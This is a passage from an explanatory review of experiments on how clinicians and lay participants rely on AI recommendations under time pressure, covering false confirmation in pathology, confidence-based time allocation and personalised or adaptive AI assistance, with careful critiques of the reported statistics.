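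Half of these 38 harmful changes occurred with time pressure and half without it, so time pressure did not make them more common. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the changes more severe, because the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. With only 19 estimates in each group, that difference has a standard error of about six points, so it could easily be due to chance.

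### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

Suppose a sample contains 15% tumour cells, the pathologist estimates 30%, and the AI estimates 33%. The AI's estimate then supports running a test that may not work. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation. It is hard to catch because the AI's estimate is close to hers, which gives her no reason to look again.

When the AI's estimate was wrong, experts gave it more weight if it was within 15 points of their own first estimate and erred in the same direction. In those cases, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the AI's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI was close, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

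This fits false confirmation, but the evidence is not strong. The difference between 0.60 and 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could explain it. The higher confidence may partly reflect easier images, on which experts and AI would be more likely to agree anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse, and they report that it weakened it instead. They measured this by how closely the distance between the final estimate and the AI's figure depended on the initial distance. If people move a fixed share of the way towards the AI, the two distances have a simple relation:

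Remaining distance to the AI = (1 − share of the way moved) × initial distance to the AI

The slope between the two distances was 0.65 without time pressure and 0.56 with it. By this formula, people moved 35% of the way to the AI's estimate without time pressure and 44% with it. Greater reliance on the AI would lower the slope in this way, so the drop does not show that agreement with the AI had become less persuasive. The comparison between close and distant AI estimates would be a better test, but Rosbach and colleagues did not repeat it with and without time pressure.

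### Are experts harder to sway?

Trauma providers changed their minds less readily than lay participants. They corrected 23% of their errors after correct recommendations, while volunteers in the face-matching experiment changed nearly half as many answers as they had got wrong. This difference may have more to do with what people knew about the AI than with their expertise. The volunteers knew that their system was right 92% of the time, while the providers knew only that theirs could make mistakes.

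The pathologists do not seem especially resistant to advice, since they moved 51% of the way towards it on average. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way on average, or about 45% when the advice came from an algorithm. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk moved 54% of the way. Differences in method make the comparison rough.

In the pathology experiment, experience affected weight of advice more than the countdown did. Weight of advice fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience groups, which ranged from under five years to over 15. Going from the least to the most experienced group would lower it by 0.18, three times the change under time pressure. Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the estimate for that group is uncertain.

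Bad advice can mislead experienced people even when they have no deadline. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

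Seniority may also change what clinicians do with the time an AI saves them. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that, in a test in kidney medicine and obstetrics, junior clinicians used the AI as a starting point to speed up their analysis, while senior clinicians used the extra time to check and criticise it. Both groups reported a workload about six points lower on a 100-point scale, though the reduction was statistically significant only among the juniors. Under a tight deadline, the senior clinicians would have had more to lose, because they would have had to cut this checking.

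### What a countdown leaves out

Pathologists more often have a stack of slides to finish than a countdown for each image, so they can hurry through the easy slides to leave time for the hard ones. *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning* describes a test closer to these conditions, in which trainees had an hour to diagnose 100 slides. Some used an AI that coloured abnormal areas, and they could switch the colours on and off. They had an average of 36 seconds per slide, but could ignore the colours on an obvious slide and spend two minutes studying them on a doubtful one, which a ten-second countdown for each image would not allow.

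A countdown also doesn't reproduce the stress of an emergency. According to *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), stress can make people rely more on mental shortcuts, reject correct solutions, or delay decisions. A frightened or overloaded doctor might therefore follow an AI's advice less often than a calm doctor given the same 30 seconds.

Emergency physicians are also interrupted as often as seven times an hour, according to *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*. The effect on accuracy is unclear. The same article cites a study in which interrupted radiology residents were 12% more likely to make diagnostic errors. But *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments, one with added time pressure, in which interruptions had no detectable effect on accuracy. An interruption could still matter for AI help if it comes just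 as the recommendation appears.

The mix of patients in a test can change how doctors judge them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared the original screening of a group of women with radiologists' judgments of the same women in a study with an unusually high share of cancers. The study radiologists caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Mastrianni and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, which is probably why unaided providers did little better than chance. On an ordinary shift, with more clear-cut cases, the AI would have fewer mistakes to correct.

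The trauma providers and the pathologists all worked alone. This limitation matters more for trauma care, where a team leader stands at the foot of the bed and listens to reports from colleagues. Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Decision Making* that designers of AI for such teams have to consider collaboration and who controls decisions. If the whole team can see the screen, a leader who overrules the AI does so in front of them. A nurse who sees "transfuse" may also start fetching blood before the leader has decided, so the recommendation could affect what the team does even if the leader never looks at it.

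## Tests of giving more time or different help to some decisions

A pathologist with an hour for 100 slides can save time on the easy ones, but she first has to identify them. Many AI systems produce a confidence score with each recommendation, so a hospital could use the scores to give her more time on slides where the AI is likely to be wrong. It could also vary the help, for instance by hiding doubtful recommendations from people who tend to follow bad ones.

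### Dividing a fixed amount of time

Rastogi and colleagues worked out how to divide the time when the total is fixed. Their rule sorts cases by whether the AI's confidence is high or low, and gives every case in a group the same time. The accuracy of person and AI together is then:

Average accuracy = (share of low-confidence cases × accuracy on them) + (share of high-confidence cases × accuracy on them)

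The times also have to fit the budget:

(share of low-confidence cases × seconds for each) + (share of high-confidence cases × seconds for each) = total seconds / number of cases

With no time at all, a person can only accept the recommendation, so the person and the AI together are exactly as accurate as the AI alone. With more time, people rely more on their own judgment. The rule depends on Rastogi and colleagues' assumption that this never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases, where people should judge better than the AI, and never raises it on high-confidence cases, where the AI should judge better.

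If that is true, taking a second from a high-confidence case does no harm, and neither does adding it to a low-confidence one. The same goes for the next second, so the best plan is to continue until high-confidence cases have the shortest time allowed:

Seconds for each high-confidence case = minimum

Seconds for each low-confidence case = (average seconds per case − share of high-confidence cases × minimum) / share of low-confidence cases

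The pathologist has an average of 36 seconds per slide. If the AI's confidence is high for 75 of the 100 slides and she spends the minimum of 12 seconds on each of those, she has (36 − 0.75 × 12) / 0.25 = 108 seconds for each of the other 25. In theory the minimum could be zero, and she would never look at the 75 slides, but Rastogi and colleagues advise against that in case the confidence scores are unreliable.

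### When the assumption fails

An AI may be confident and wrong, perhaps because a new scanner produces images unlike its training data. The rule then gives the pathologist less time to review the cases with the errors they most need to catch.

Even with reliable confidence scores, the case for giving her extra time on low-confidence slides depends on her being better than the AI on those slides and worse on high-confidence ones. If she is better on both, extra time helps everywhere and should go wherever another second helps most, which might be the high-confidence slides. If she is worse on both, she should accept every recommendation.

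Accuracy may also change unevenly with time. For example, in ten seconds she might notice one feature that seems to contradict the AI and reject a correct recommendation, when a longer look would have reassured her. The rule also maximises the number of right answers, so it treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad.

### The rule in practice

Rastogi and colleagues tested the rule with 479 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the same task of predicting whether students would pass. They trained the AI on only seven of the ten facts that participants saw, so that participants had some knowledge the AI lacked. Each person judged 40 students, and the AI's confidence was high for half of them.

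| Group | Seconds per student | Right answers overall | Right answers when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time set by the rule | 10 (high confidence) or 25 (low) | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time set by the rule, confidence shown | 10 (high confidence) or 25 (low) | 61.9% | 43.8% |

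The rule of giving people less time for high-confidence predictions did not improve overall accuracy on its own. One reason is that people who had only ten seconds for these predictions agreed with 84% of them, compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random time. Under the rule's assumption, less time should have produced more agreement. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people came to distrust the AI because it was wrong most often about the students they studied longest.

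The last group also saw the word "low" or "high" for the AI's confidence. Rastogi and colleagues call this label an explanation because it showed people why they had more or less time, but it gave no reasons for the AI's predictions. With the label, people gave more right answers when the AI was wrong with low confidence (p = 0.003 in a one-sided test). No group saw the label with equal time for every student, so the experiment cannot show whether the label would have worked without the extra seconds.

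The improvement also added only about 1.6 right answers per 100 students overall, because accuracy rose from 37.5% to 43.8% only on the students the AI was wrong about with low confidence, which the reported accuracies imply were 10 of the 40. People who judged the same 10 students without the AI, also in 25 seconds, were right 61.8% of the time, so seeing a wrong prediction still lowered accuracy considerably, even with a warning and time to think.

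### People who often follow bad recommendations

Swaroop and colleagues explored whether some people, as well as some cases, need different help. Using data from their second alien-puzzle experiment, they split participants into two equal groups by how often they followed bad recommendations. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without timers (p < 0.0001 for both). The test statistics imply that about two-thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with the half expected by chance. Overreliance was therefore fairly stable within a session, but classifying people after the first ten minutes would still put about one in three in the wrong group for the last ten.

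Swaroop and colleagues then compared the two orders among people under time pressure who saw both. On hard puzzles, the more overreliant group scored 55% with AI-before and 70% with AI-after. The less overreliant group scored about the same in either order, so answering first mainly slowed them down.

These figures come from few answers. About 46 people were in this condition, so each group had about 23. At their average speed, each person would have seen three or four hard puzzles in each order. Swaroop and colleagues report no significance test for the 15-point gap. It is also the most striking result from several comparisons they made after collecting the data.

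Grouping people afterwards by their behaviour creates a further problem. The less overreliant group was defined as people who followed few bad recommendations, so AI-after had fewer mistakes to prevent and these people will also tend to be more accurate. Swaroop and colleagues partly addressed this by classifying people on the first half of the session and scoring them on the second. The less overreliant group still mostly outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but there is no such check for the 55% and 70% figures.

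### Adapting help after two planted errors

The same four researchers later tested adapting the assistance while people worked. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) used the alien puzzles, with timers for everyone. The researchers planted puzzles with deliberately wrong recommendations to identify overreliant people quickly. In a first experiment with 147 people, they could identify a person's group with 92% accuracy from the answers to two planted puzzles. But they defined the groups using all the answers from the first ten minutes, apparently including the planted ones, so 92% probably overstates how well the method predicts later behaviour.

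In the second experiment, 526 people received a random mix of help for about six minutes, until they had answered two planted puzzles. Some then received personalised help. More overreliant people saw the AI's output before answering when the AI was certain, and got no AI help when it was uncertain. Less overreliant people saw the output before answering, except on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, where they answered first and then saw it. The personalised help never showed people the AI's output after they had answered a hard puzzle, so the experiment did not retest the earlier gain from 55% to 70%.

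The table shows accuracy in percentage points above or below the AI's own.

| Help | More overreliant: accuracy | Seconds | Less overreliant: accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +3 | 32.5 | +5 | 50.6 |
| Meant for the other group | −3 | 37.5 | +8 | 39.8 |
| Always AI-before | −3 | 31.0 | +9 | 43.5 |
| Random mix | −10 | 39.1 | +9 | 48.6 |

The more overreliant group was more accurate with personalised help than with any of the alternatives (p ≤ 0.006). In the less overreliant group, personalised help did not significantly change accuracy, but it made people slower than AI-before did (p = 0.02). Across all participants, personalised help did no better than always using AI-before, and both averaged four points above the AI. The experiment had no group that always used AI-after.

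The benefit to overreliant people also depended on unusually good information about when the AI was wrong. The software treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so it hid every wrong recommendation and no right ones. With a real confidence score, it would hide some right recommendations and show some wrong ones.

Less overreliant people did at least as well with the help designed for more overreliant people. They scored eight points above the AI in about 40 seconds per puzzle with that help, compared with five points in 51 seconds with the help designed for them. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in speed is very unlikely to be (p = 0.0002). Hiding wrong recommendations from everyone might therefore have worked better than personalising the help, and it would not have required finding out who was overreliant.

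Personalised help can change the habits it adapts to. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that it started too early for people to learn to check the AI's output. In the second half of the session, less overreliant people followed 41% of wrong recommendations with personalised help and 18% with the random mix. Some of those with personalised help seem to have ignored the AI altogether, which made them slow.

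A hospital could hardly show physicians deliberately wrong recommendations for real patients. It could use training cases, but physicians may check recommendations more carefully there than on a busy shift. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* proposes a different approach. Its tool, Modiste, starts with no information about a person and learns which form of help suits them.

### Learning which help to show

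*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) found that adaptive support clearly beat fixed designs. Participants chose suitable exercises for fictional people, and the software could offer a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help.

The researchers collected answers from 142 people who received these kinds of help largely at random. They then sorted the answers into 64 situations, defined by factors such as the person's record on similar questions and how much they enjoyed thinking. To maximise accuracy, the software used whichever kind of help had worked best in each situation. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, this led to more accurate answers than always showing a recommendation with an explanation, always showing an explanation alone, or choosing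 the help at random.

Here too, the software had information about whether the AI was right, which gave it an advantage over every fixed design. The experiments also compared kinds of help but not time limits. A system trained on data from unhurried people might select explanations that an emergency physician has no time to read.

Other systems adapt to the user's state of mind. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted an AI's help to how much the user trusted it, and report a 20% improvement in decision accuracy. They also reduced overreliance by forcing pauses at selected moments. A pause might stop a physician from accepting a bad recommendation, but if she has only 30 seconds to decide, it would also take time she needs for the patient.

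*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes software that detects mental overload from mouse movements and the skin's electrical activity, then offers help. People got 62% of tasks right when help came as overload was detected, compared with 51% and 55% in the groups that received it at deliberately wrong or random times. These comparisons show that timing mattered, but not that sensing overload works better than leaving help available throughout.

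### Explanations in stages and simpler signals

People can stop before reading an explanation if it appears only after the recommendation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this sequence with 27 people solving visual pattern puzzles. Participants first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI, and could revise their own answer after each.

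| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident (p = 0.010) but no more accurate. A designer could reasonably leave it out for puzzles like these when people have little time to decide.

That would have been a mistake in another of their experiments, in which 80 people answered questions from a law school admission test. People who saw an AI-written explanation with the AI's answer were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw the answer alone. A verbal argument may be easier to check in writing than a visual pattern. But the explanations came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 for the law questions, so their quality may partly explain why the results differed.

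Simpler AI output can also help. Hoong reports a randomised experiment in which loan specialists made better decisions with a coarser version of an AI's risk score than with the full score or no AI. Rastogi and colleagues' "low" or "high" label is similarly coarse, and a physician could read it at a glance.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate decisions would have been if people had no say when the AI was confident. Using the answers of people who had seen the AI's probabilities for the visual puzzles, they accepted the AI's top choice whenever it was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This policy is close to Rastogi and colleagues' rule with a minimum time of zero. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people made every decision. All of the gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, 95% instead of 76%. This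 outweighed a small loss from correcting fewer of its errors, 31% instead of 38%. The calculation covers only ten puzzles and the answers of 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues did not test the policy on a new group.
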